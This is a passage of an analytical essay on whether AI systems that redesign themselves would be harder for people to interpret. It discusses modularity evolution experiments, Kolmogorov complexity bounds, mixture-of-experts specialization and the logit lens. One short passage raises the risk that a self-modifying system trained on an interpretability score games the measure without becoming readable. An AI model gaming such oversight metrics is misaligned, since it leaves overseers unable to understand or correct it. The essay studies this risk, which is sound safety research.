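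But another participant pointed out that an artificial network also has fixed wiring. Training changes only the strength of its connections, yet this can produce a great variety of functions. This is a good objection to fixed wiring as the whole explanation. The brain's wiring seems to help neuroscientists because it ties each function to a place. In a typical deep network, layers connect so densely that training could put a function almost anywhere. Bali and colleagues' finding that attention heads match poorly between copies of the same architecture is consistent with this.

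If brains are interpretable because their functions are tied to particular places, the comparison counts against Pope. Unlike a brain, a self-optimizing system can change where its functions are located, so it might form clear regions and then move or merge them at the next redesign. The commenter recommended connecting learned parts in specific hardcoded ways, with narrow links between them, which would require people to forbid the system from altering those connections.

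### Internal formats that the parts share

Pope also argues that the parts of a network have their own interpretability problem, because each has to use what others produce. If one part detects leaves and another detects trees, the tree detector needs the leaf detector's results in a form it can use, and some way to influence how the leaf detector changes during learning. Gradient descent does this now, and any learned replacement would have to do it too. Pope expects this need to grow as systems become more varied and distributed, which is the situation that worried Cannell most.

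He concludes that networks will use consistent internal formats. Because a network's inputs and outputs are readable by people, it must also contain machinery that translates between those formats and text or images. People could then apply the output machinery to signals from the middle of the network and read the result. Researchers had already done this with some language models. In one case, they had changed a model's stored capital of France by subtracting the model's representation of "Paris" from a neuron's stored output and adding that of "London", though the technique wasn't fully reliable.

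Cannell replied that a computer from the 1950s and one from 2021 both have inputs and outputs people can read, yet the 2021 computer is enormously harder to understand at any deep level. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers a readable interior from readable outputs alone. But Pope's argument also depends on the parts sharing a format with the output machinery, which the comparison doesn't test.

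Parts might share a format because it reduces the number of formats the system needs. If 20 parts all exchange information and every pair uses a private format, the system needs 190 formats. With a common one, each part needs only a single translation. But a common format offers little benefit to a part that communicates with just one neighbour, and two parts that change together can develop a private code that works well. The output machinery may also translate only the information that the system is preparing to express, whereas an interpreter looking for a hidden plan needs the rest of the information too.

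### Deliberate effort

Pope also thinks that people can train for interpretability, rather than relying on it to emerge as a by-product. They could add an *interpretability signal*, a measured or learned estimate of how readable a system is, to the training objective. His essay bases the signal on how well existing tools can suppress a chosen piece of knowledge in a model. A self-optimizing system could then change its architecture as well as its weights to improve the score. Pope acknowledges that a network might learn to satisfy the measure without becoming more interpretable, and he wants independent measures as a check. That risk seems greater for a system that can redesign itself, since it has more ways to satisfy the measure.

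His other proposal uses *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another. Several smaller student models with different architectures would learn from a large model, whose objective would reward it for being easy to learn from. Pope hoped that representations that are easy for many different students to learn would also be easier for people to understand. Suppose ten concepts are mixed across ten polysemantic neurons. A student would have to learn to separate the concepts before it could use any of them, so giving each concept its own neuron should make the teaching easier. A self-optimizing system would also search for architectures that weaker models can easily learn from. Companies might want this because a good teacher makes it cheaper to produce small models that are inexpensive to run.

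Cannell had already assumed that self-optimizing systems would use distillation, as he thinks the brain does when the hippocampus replays experiences to train the cortex. He observed that the brain regions most involved in distillation, perhaps including the cerebellum, were among the last that people understood or are still mysterious. Pope objected that this was different from his proposal, since as far as he knew no part of the brain learns to be easy for other parts to imitate. His distinction is sound, so the brain isn't evidence for either side on this point. His own proposal is weak where it assumes that what is easy for a student network to learn is also easy for people to understand, because a student network may learn easily from a mixture that would baffle a human reader.

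Pope and Cannell disagreed less about sparsity. Pope thought that fairly simple changes to training would give much sparser representations, and Cannell agreed that sparsity can help interpreters by reducing complexity and filtering noise. But Cannell doubted that the degree of sparsity that is best for performance would also be best for interpretability. If the two differ, developers who want the more interpretable version would have to give up some performance. Pope expected the loss to be small, since so few people had tried to avoid it.

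Much therefore depends on whether developers make the effort. Another commenter under Cannell's post had improved on three published deep learning papers in a few months, each time because the paper's authors had not fully understood why their technique worked. Networks often work well enough despite such gaps in understanding, so people have less reason to find out what is happening inside them.

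Interest in interpretability has grown since Pope wrote. By 2025, Amodei was convinced that interpretability researchers were on the right track, but he thought AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reports that successes were accumulating quickly, while colleagues' reactions still ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Cannell assumed that spending would stay roughly the same, which now looks too pessimistic, though spending would also have to keep up with the systems.

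### What evidence each claim needs

To support the claim about specialised regions, researchers would have to show that systems that optimize their own architecture form parts with distinct jobs when nobody imposes a wiring cost or rewards modularity. Those parts would have to be clearer than those in a human-designed network of equal capability. To address the dispute about fixed wiring, researchers would also have to show that a map of the parts stays accurate after the system redesigns itself.

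To support the claim about shared formats, researchers would need a decoder that works on many parts of a system, including parts that don't feed directly into its output, and that keeps working after the architecture changes. They would also have to change what the decoder reads and correctly predict how the system's behaviour will change.

An interpretability signal is useful if training a system on it also makes the system more interpretable by measures not used in training. The teaching proposal needs an experiment with human readers, because a student model can succeed without people understanding the teacher any better. Both approaches also need a comparison with a system trained only for performance, to measure how much the added interpretability reduces capability.

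## The case that capability, not construction, sets the difficulty

Cannell and Pope disagree about whether self-optimization would make AI systems easier or harder to interpret, but both think how a system is built matters a great deal. Other writers think a capable system is hard to interpret because it knows so much, and that it would be about as hard whether people wrote it by hand, trained it with gradient descent or let it design itself. On this view, self-optimization would matter mainly because it produces more capable systems.

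### Where a system keeps what it knows

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that AI models are hard to interpret because of what they can do. 1a3orn is responding to people who blame the difficulty on large tables of weights and want to build AI from something else. Image networks learn lines, then curves, then eyes and faces, because images contain those things. Text can describe anything, even things that could not exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent much of the world. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any machine learning model that predicts text as well as a transformer would also be very hard to interpret at first. 1a3orn doesn't see this as a reason to give up, since Kepler found his laws in Tycho Brahe's vast tables of astronomical data.

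In a comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, reaches a similar conclusion by asking where a system would store a fact like "tires are usually black". If programmers write the fact into the source code, they also have to write in everything else the system needs to know, and the code becomes hopelessly complicated because the world is complicated. If they leave it out, the code must define a learning algorithm that works out the colour of tires for itself. That algorithm may be short and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a model that critics of opaque AI consider inscrutable. A self-optimizing system can likewise move a fact between its weights and its code, but it has to store the fact somewhere.

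A graph with named nodes can look easier to interpret than it is, because its mathematics doesn't use the names. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers a standard example in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. People find this graph easy to read, but it would make the same predictions if random strings replaced the words. The same graph could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect a person's sleep and so the next day's work.

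Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world, so an unlabelled graph presents the same problem as a network. Labels can also mislead, because people may assume without checking that a node called "tree" tracks trees. If a self-optimizing system wrote its knowledge as a graph and named the nodes itself, people would still have to test every name.

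A commenter thought Wentworth's title claimed too much. If a graph needs 5 parameters to solve a problem and a network needs 5,000, the graph is easier to interpret. But people can't read either one if the graph needs a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion. This seems right, so the claim that construction doesn't matter would apply only to large systems.

1a3orn also concedes that some constructions are harder to interpret than others. Among systems made of many simple connected units, 1a3orn thinks networks that run as synchronised matrix operations are the easiest to interpret. Artificial neurons that fire at their own times, as biological ones do, would be much harder to follow, and on analogue hardware even reading the strength of one connection could be a massive undertaking. A self-optimizing system might adopt such designs if they ran faster or used less energy, and could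 then become harder to interpret without knowing anything more.

### What a structured design could still offer

Some people who favour structured designs accept that nobody will read a whole world model, so they want to separate it from the rule that turns beliefs into decisions. Even if the world model contained a billion facts, the procedure for updating beliefs and the statement of the system's goals could stay short enough for people to read and prove theorems about. A language model uses the same weights to store knowledge and make decisions, so researchers can't examine its decision rule separately. If a self-optimizing system kept its world model and decision rule apart through every redesign, people could understand an important part of it no matter how much it knew.

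Goals refer to things in the world model, so even a readable goal such as "protect people" depends on whatever part of the unreadable model represents people, and someone has to find that part and check it. A strange belief can also make a readable goal produce strange behaviour. An AI that wants paperclips might do almost anything if it believes it lives in a simulation whose owners will reward it with real paperclips.

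Another argument for structure comes from computer security, where engineers restrict how people may write a complex program because checking an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. Anyone can write a program that is certain to halt, but for some existing programs nobody can make a good guess about whether they will. The Collatz conjecture shows how small such a program can be. The program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Despite much work, mathematicians have not proved that every starting number leads to 1. A suitably restricted method of construction would never produce a system whose safety depended on a question like that.

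I find this the best reason to think construction matters, but it covers only part of what interpreters want to know. A proof that a program halts, or that it never changes a protected file, doesn't explain what a learned table inside it means. A self-optimizing system would also have to obey the restrictions every time it edited itself. A commenter on Wyeth's essay warned that transparent structure needn't produce transparent behaviour, because even very simple dynamic systems can be unpredictable, and more so when they modify themselves.

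### Wyeth's stronger claim

An old hope in AI safety is that someone might write a short, elegant program for intelligence and understand every line of it. Wyeth thinks a fairly short program is possible, but that it learns and "self-modifies, and eventually it looks like noise". If so, being able to read the original program might do little for safety. He describes his essay as intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification. He draws on deep learning, where fairly simple training algorithms produce extremely complicated networks, and on two theorems and a point about compression.

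A perfectly compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it. If understanding is a kind of compression, a mind full of deep knowledge would also look random from outside. But optimizing a system's performance doesn't necessarily make the system as short as possible, and engineers can still shrink many trained networks. Something close to its shortest form can also be readable, like the three rules of tic-tac-toe.

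### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could learn to predict every sequence that isn't too complex. He measured complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

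Take any predictor $p$ and build a sequence $\omega$ by always doing the opposite of what $p$ forecasts:

$$x_1 = 1 - p(\,), \qquad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \qquad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1 x_2), \quad \ldots$$

The predictor gets every bit wrong. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat is wrong about every bit of 101010..., even though the pattern is simple. A better predictor that recognises alternation would learn this sequence but fail on a different one.

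To produce $\omega$, a program needs only a copy of $p$ and a few instructions that reverse its guesses. If those instructions take $c$ bits, then $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It can't learn $\omega$, so $\omega$ must be more complex than $n$. Together these give

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c,$$

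and therefore $K(p) > n - c$. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used a diagonal argument of this sort against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal rule of induction.

Legg also showed that such a predictor needn't be much longer than $n$ bits. It runs all the programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and follows the first one on the list whose output matches the sequence so far. It uses the number of those programs that produce output forever to determine when to stop waiting for the others. That number takes roughly $n$ bits to write down, so it accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. A person could understand the procedure in a few minutes but couldn't learn anything about tires or the rest of the world from the number. The high complexity that Legg's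 theorem requires therefore needn't be knowledge spread through an unreadable mechanism.

### What nobody could prove, and programs with no fastest version

Legg also proved that mathematicians could never verify the most powerful of these predictors. His proof starts with a consistent set of axioms rich enough to discuss predictors. A program searches through all the proofs from these axioms until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, then outputs that predictor.

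The search program is short because it contains only a fixed part and the number $n$, and writing 1,000 takes about 10 bits. But its output would need a complexity of about $n$, and by definition a program can't output anything more complex than its own length. For large enough $n$ the search must fail, so the proof doesn't exist, even though infinitely many such predictors do. Legg estimated that this happens when $n$ is around 1,000 bits, which is tiny for software.

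He concluded that research on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But his result concerns the guarantee that a predictor will eventually learn every sequence below some level of complexity. Engineers don't need that guarantee to prove that a self-optimizing system never edits a protected part of its code, so his result doesn't refute the security argument for restricted construction.

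The other theorem Wyeth uses is Blum's speedup theorem, which the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967. It shows that some computable problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs, another that is much faster than that one, and so on.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay sketched why. Solving the problem involves simulating a list of programs, with far more computation going to those near the top. A faster solution replaces the first few simulations with a stored table of their results, and a still faster one uses a longer table. Some entries record that a program never halts, even though the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it.

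This resembles the future Wyeth describes, because each improvement swaps a calculation that people could follow for a longer list of unexplained results. But Blum proved only that such problems exist, not that translation or driving is one of them. The commenter also claimed that there is a fastest solution among the ones people could prove correct. If that is right, a self-optimizing system that accepted only provable speedups would eventually run out of them.

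### What self-modification can add

Legg's theorem concerns the worst case, in which the predictor has to learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, including one built to defeat it. A real system has to learn only about its own world. As *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains, every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. When the assumptions fit, a short predictor can learn something far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats a million random bits forever.

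Legg found one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose first $n$ bits some program can write in fewer than $2^n$ steps, once $n$ is large enough. That limit exceeds $10^{30}$ steps by the hundredth bit, so only sequences that nobody could compute in practice require a complex predictor. The short predictor is just as impractical, since it tries every program of up to $n$ bits on each guess. Legg pointed out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, so a powerful predictor that is also fast may have to be long. This is a more plausible version of Wyeth's worry, but it doesn't settle how long the predictor must be or whether people could read it.

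There is also a limit on how complex a self-modifying system can become. Suppose the system is deterministic, starts from a seed program $s$ and has read the data $d_t$ by step $t$. Someone with the seed, the data and the number $t$ could recreate its state $x_t$ by running the seed for $t$ steps. So

$$K(x_t) \le K(s, d_t, t) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the program that does the running. The number $t$ adds very little. Legg's paper gives a way of writing whole numbers that takes at most $\log_2 t + 2\log_2\log_2 t + 1$ bits, or 73 bits for a billion billion steps. A one-megabyte seed that read no data could rewrite itself that many times and fill a warehouse of disks, and the shortest description of the result would still be about one megabyte.

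Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about closed systems in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He imagined a program that runs an evolutionary tournament among $10^{44}$ simulated organisms and prints the winner after a set number of generations. The winner may look far more intricate than its ancestors, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program that set up the tournament. The bound needs a term for $t$ because picking one moment out of a history takes information. In Yudkowsky's example of this, a program to print the whole universe might need only the laws of physics, perhaps 500 bits, while a program to print just the Earth would need far more because it would have to specify where the Earth is.

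The bound is a problem for Wyeth's use of Legg's theorem. If a short self-modifier reads no data, its complexity stays close to that of its seed, so it can never become one of Legg's powerful predictors. Its code might look like noise, but it would still have a short description. Any large increase in complexity has to come from data, counting truly random choices as data. This supports 1a3orn and Byrnes. A system that has learned from most of the internet may need a long description because the internet does, whether gradient descent or the system itself arranged what it learned.

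But Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability. Yudkowsky remarks that taking in random bits would increase it. A commenter under *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* adds that programs can improve themselves by finding faster versions that do the same job, which requires no increase in complexity.

Self-modification can add computation between the seed and the result. The physicist Charles Bennett measures this by *logical depth*, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). Roughly, an object's depth is the time that its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A million ones in a row are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program contains the whole list and only has to print it.

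More exactly, an object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps could be shortened by at least $s$ bits. Any quicker account of the object's origin would then need at least $s$ bits of ad hoc assumptions. Bennett also proved that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one (the slow growth law). *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) proves similar results for two versions of depth that limit the computing available.

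### A reader with the seed and the log

Someone who has the seed, the data and a complete log can rerun a self-optimizing system and stop it at any edit. They can compare the system before and after the edit, or rerun it without the edit to see what changes. If each edit took little computing, the log also breaks a result that took a lot of computing into many small steps. Checking all of them could take a very long time, but people could divide the work.

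Someone who has only the final code may be much worse off. Bennett calls an object *cryptic* if finding a nearly shortest program for it is computationally hard. Cryptographers rely on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse, so cryptic objects probably exist, though nobody has proved it. A short history could explain a self-optimizing system's present form and yet be impractical to recover from the code. Losing the log could therefore make the system harder to interpret without changing the knowledge it contains.

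But rerunning a system reproduces it without explaining it, as with training today's language models. Bennett gives the example of an Earth where every accident in its history came from a deterministic pseudorandom generator. Living things there would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about as much logical depth as they have now. Similarly, recording every random seed makes a system easier to reproduce, but not necessarily easier to understand.

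The bound also doesn't account for how a system stores its knowledge. One system might run a readable procedure whenever it needs an answer, while another keeps only a huge table of answers that the procedure once produced. The two could have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, but people would find the first much easier to understand. The table would give answers faster, so a system that optimized itself for speed might well end up using one. Knowledge may set a minimum on how much there is to explain, but construction still affects how much of it people can read.

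### Olah's curve and alien concepts

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes Olah as believing that interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models become stronger. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote the essay and stresses that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. This picture is more complicated than the steady fall we might expect if knowledge makes systems hard to interpret.

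Very simple models are easy to interpret. Linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. Somewhat larger models are harder, and Olah theorized that this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Stronger models have room for clearer concepts. He had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier. He expected the improvement to continue until about human level, after which models would move towards clear concepts that were increasingly alien to people.

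The comparison of InceptionV1 with AlexNet is weak evidence for the curve, because the two networks also have different architectures. Later evidence for the rise in the middle is mixed. A larger network has less need for superposition, but it may also represent more rare features, so its individual neurons needn't become any clearer. The readable features that sparse autoencoders found in Claude 3 Sonnet fit Olah's expectation that strong models have clear concepts, even if those concepts don't line up with single neurons. But since larger models also need larger autoencoders, the concepts could be getting clearer while taking more compute to find. None of these studies measured interpretability across the whole curve.

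The final fall in interpretability depends on whether strong systems would develop alien concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago's existential risk programme, gives several reasons to think they would. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and the concepts people use partly reflect human needs and brains. Other concepts might also work better than ours or match the world more closely. New concepts take computation to develop and sometimes to use, as when someone calculates a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics, but according to the essay this should matter less for more advanced systems.

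According to the essay, some concepts would probably stay familiar. Even a very advanced system might keep a familiar concept of dogs, because the best way to predict what people will call a dog is probably to use the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to change. People have replaced many of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter but not their idea of a dog, and a system that went beyond human science would probably replace some of ours. According to the essay, systems would probably also form new concepts for special purposes, such as the idea of a pawn, which is useful only to someone who plays chess. One such purpose for a self-optimizing system would be designing learning systems, so the concepts it used to redesign itself could be among the hardest for people to recognise.

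Mathematics produced by language models offers some early evidence, though people disagree about what it shows. One forum writer argued that when the best human mathematicians do great work, others have to spend days or weeks building up new concepts to follow it, whereas specialists can follow a language model's proof at once. Another doubted that this was obvious. In discussion of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, a choice of weights seemed odd and unmotivated until readers saw that it encoded the identity

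$$\sum_{q \mid n} \Lambda(q) = \log n,$$

which expresses the fact that every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Here $\Lambda(q)$ is $\log p$ when $q$ is a power of a prime $p$, and zero otherwise. An idea that looks alien may therefore turn out to have a familiar explanation. But a proof is written in a language that mathematicians share, and the weights of a network are not.

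Hubinger thought the last fall in interpretability might only reflect the limits of a human overseer. He considered it plausible that interpretability would keep rising or level off if AI systems helped the overseer.

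## Whether optimization produces parts and internal formats that people can read

Pope predicted that self-optimizing systems would form specialized parts, and that those parts would exchange information in a format people could translate. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction on a system that freely redesigns itself. But researchers have evolved small networks under different pressures and looked inside language models for parts and formats that nobody designed. In these systems, both predictions hold under some conditions and fail under others.

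### Measuring modularity

The usual measure of modularity is $Q$, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan described in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. We start with a proposed division of the network into groups and find the share of connections that stay inside a group. We then subtract the share we would expect if every unit kept its number of connections but chose its partners at random. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) writes this as a sum over the groups $c$:

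$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{E_c^{\mathrm{in}}}{E} - \left( \frac{2E_c^{\mathrm{in}} + E_c^{\mathrm{out}}}{2E} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here $E$ is the number of connections in the whole network, $E_c^{\mathrm{in}}$ the number inside group $c$, and $E_c^{\mathrm{out}}$ the number that lead out of it.

Take six units that form two triangles, with one more connection joining a corner of the first to a corner of the second. There are 7 connections in all, and each triangle has 3 inside it and 1 leading out. If each triangle is a group, it contributes

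$$\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{2 \cdot 3 + 1}{14}\right)^2 \approx 0.179,$$

so $Q$ is about 0.36. Moving one of the two joined corners into the other group lowers $Q$ to 0.12, and putting all six units in a single group gives exactly 0. A network's modularity is the $Q$ of its best division.

The maximum is 1, and Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong groups typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) recommends treating such numbers with caution. Larger networks usually score higher, and a random network can score very high by chance, so a score needs to be compared with those of random networks of the same size. $Q$ also depends only on the connections, not on what the units do. The two triangles would score 0.36 whether one detected faces and the other voices or neither did anything a person could describe.

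### Two pressures that produced modules

Most attempts to evolve modular neural networks by rewarding performance alone have failed. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon succeeded in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) by evolving simulated networks towards goals that kept changing but shared the same subproblems. One of their tasks uses a retina of eight pixels, in which certain patterns on the left half and certain patterns on the right half count as objects. The goal might be to report whether there is an object on both sides, and later whether there is one on either side. Both goals require a left detector and a right detector, and only the step that combines their outputs changes. The networks became modular under changing goals like these but not under a fixed goal.

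Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. They note that such changing goals can also make evolution much faster. The effect weakens when the goals change too slowly.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized connections instead. Their networks had to detect whether there was an object on both sides of the retina, and were scored on all 256 possible patterns. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower sum of squared connection lengths, but this second criterion applied only 25 percent of the time. Each condition had 50 trials, with 1,000 networks evolving over 25,000 generations.

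| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one unit that solves the left side perfectly and one that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when the goal became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

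Penalizing connections improved both performance and modularity. To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of total penalty and modularity. Networks with perfect scores existed throughout this space, including many with high penalties and low modularity, so selection for performance alone did not push evolution toward modular networks. The high-scoring networks with the lowest penalties were all modular.

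Two of their checks matter for software, where a long connection takes no more resources than a short one. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of length, produced much the same modularity. But making mutations ten times as likely to delete connections as to add them did not produce modular networks. It seems that the penalty has to affect which networks survive and a tendency to propose simpler networks isn't enough.

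A penalty on connections can also arrange modules into levels. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that networks without such a penalty did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. Networks with the penalty became both modular and hierarchical, and they adapted faster to new environments.

All these networks were tiny. The retina networks had at most 23 units, including the eight inputs. The same pressures might not have the same effect on a network with billions of weights.

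### Whether a structural module has a name

Clune and colleagues also had their networks report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a problem that does not divide into parts. A connection cost still raised $Q$ above its level in networks selected for performance alone, though not as high as on the two-sided problem. A cluster of connections can therefore form even when there is no subproblem for it to solve. Even on the two-sided problem, 44 percent of the trials with a connection cost ended without the left and right inputs in separate modules.

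Clune and colleagues remark that functional modules make evolved networks easier to understand. This is plausible for their retina task, where anyone who sees the wiring can guess that one half of the network handles the left side of the retina. But the researchers already knew the two subproblems. Someone who finds two clusters in an unfamiliar network knows only that the units in each cluster interact mostly with one another, and still has to work out what each cluster does.

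*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) divided networks into groups of neurons with strong weights inside the groups and weak weights between them. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights randomly shuffled. Gradient descent evidently produces some modularity even when training doesn't explicitly reward it. But a network can be more clusterable than a shuffled copy of itself and still be mostly non-modular, and the comparison doesn't test whether a person could describe what the clusters do.

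### What experts in language models specialise in

Many recent language models have parts that are much easier to locate. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output of such a layer is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it did not choose. Developers use this design mainly because it makes a large model cheaper to run. They fix where one expert ends and the next begins, but training determines what each expert does. This makes the experts a fair test of whether parts that form for the sake of efficiency are also parts that people can name.

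In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with the corresponding layers of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They looked for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, in 12 models. For each concept, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without it, then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier works with $k = 1$, the model has a neuron that tracks the concept by itself.

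One neuron was often nearly enough in the experts, while the dense models typically needed several. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all seven billion. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, did worse than a Qwen model that activates about 6 percent.

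These results support Pope's view that a change aimed only at efficiency could make a system easier to interpret. The results somewhat favour the experts, because Herbst and colleagues tested only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert in question, and they reported the best expert in the whole model. They also chose the 58 concepts beforehand, so the test shows that people can often find a neuron for a concept they already have, but not that most neurons correspond to a concept people would recognise.

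Herbst and colleagues then used a language model to label whole experts based on the text on which each was most active. They concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. If so, researchers trying to interpret a model could start with hundreds of experts instead of millions of neurons.

*RouterInterp* (2026) suggests a less tidy picture, in which an expert resembles a polysemantic neuron, with several unrelated specialities. The study used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then grouped those features by meaning. All 20 would fall into one group if each expert had a single coherent domain, but they were spread over many unrelated groups. Predictions of the router's choices also generally got worse when the study kept fewer features.

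Both accounts could be right, because they measure different things. *RouterInterp* examines what causes a token to be sent to an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues selected text by how much the expert contributed to the model's output. An expert can receive a token and then do almost nothing with it, so it might receive many kinds of tokens but contribute strongly on only one kind. A label based on its strongest contributions would then omit everything else it does, and an interpreter who relied on the label could miss something important.

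*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) explains why efficiency might produce experts whose specialties people cannot name. A mixture-of-experts model has to send different inputs to different experts, or the experts would become copies of one another and waste parameters. Training therefore pushes the experts to differ, but it does not push them toward the categories people would use. The researchers do not expect the router to group inputs by similarity as people would unless developers add an objective for it.

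Other evidence on mixture-of-experts models is also divided. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites growing evidence that experts specialise by function or meaning, and work in which switching off particular experts reliably changed a model's behaviour. But it also cites a claim that sparse routing spreads knowledge over more places, which would make a given fact harder to locate. Several experts in different layers usually work together on one function, so an interpreter with a good label for each expert would still have to find out how they combine.

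### Which pressures a self-optimizing system would face

A self-optimizing system would probably try to use less computation, since that leaves more computing power for other things. But this pressure would differ from the one in Clune and colleagues' experiments. On present hardware, deleting a single weight from a large table saves almost no computation, because the processor multiplies by the zero anyway. Skipping a whole block of weights saves a lot, which is why mixture-of-experts models need little computation for their size. So we should expect a system that reduces its own computation to divide itself into large blocks. It is less clear whether the inside of each block would be any tidier, though the results on single neurons are encouraging.

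Changing goals are also likely, at least for a system that keeps learning while people use it. Someone might ask it to translate a contract in the morning and summarise one in the afternoon, and it would need to understand contracts for both. Ordinary training mixes such tasks together, so a network never has to switch from one goal to the next. Kashtan and Alon's pressure toward reusable parts arises only if goals change quickly enough for those parts to be useful. A system that learned from its users continuously might face that pressure, but one that retrained every few months on everything at once might not.

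A third possible pressure towards modularity, which evolution lacks, is planning for future edits. Modular designs are easier to change because a change to one module is less likely to break the others. Evolution can't plan ahead, so it favours them for this reason only weakly and indirectly. A self-optimizing system that expects to edit itself again could choose a modular design deliberately, as human engineers routinely do. This seems to me the best reason to expect self-optimizing systems to be more modular than present networks, but it applies only to systems that plan their redesigns. A system that tries random edits and keeps whatever scores better would favour modularity only weakly, much as evolution does.

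Modules that are easy to change would also change more often. The networks that adapted in 3 generations instead of 65 would have been easier to interpret, but any interpretation of them would have gone out of date sooner.

### Reading the middle layers with the output matrix

Even if people could name every part of a system, they would still need to read what the parts send each other. In a transformer, most of this information passes through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to score every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are its predictions for the next token.

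The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same table too early. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\, h_\ell$$

gives a ranked list of tokens for a layer in the middle of the model. This is the simplest version of Pope's proposal to use a network's output machinery on its internal signals. It works reasonably well in late layers, because they add only a little to a total that is already close to its final form.

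The logit lens often produces nonsense in earlier layers, because the model may store the same concept in a different direction there. Suppose a model has two dimensions, and its output table maps $(0,1)$ to "spider" and $(1,0)$ to "carpet". If an early layer stores the concept of a spider as $(1,0)$ and later layers turn that into $(0,1)$, the model would use the concept correctly, but the logit lens would show "carpet" at the early layer.

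Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for such changes. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the residual stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They then averaged this effect over a thousand varied prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

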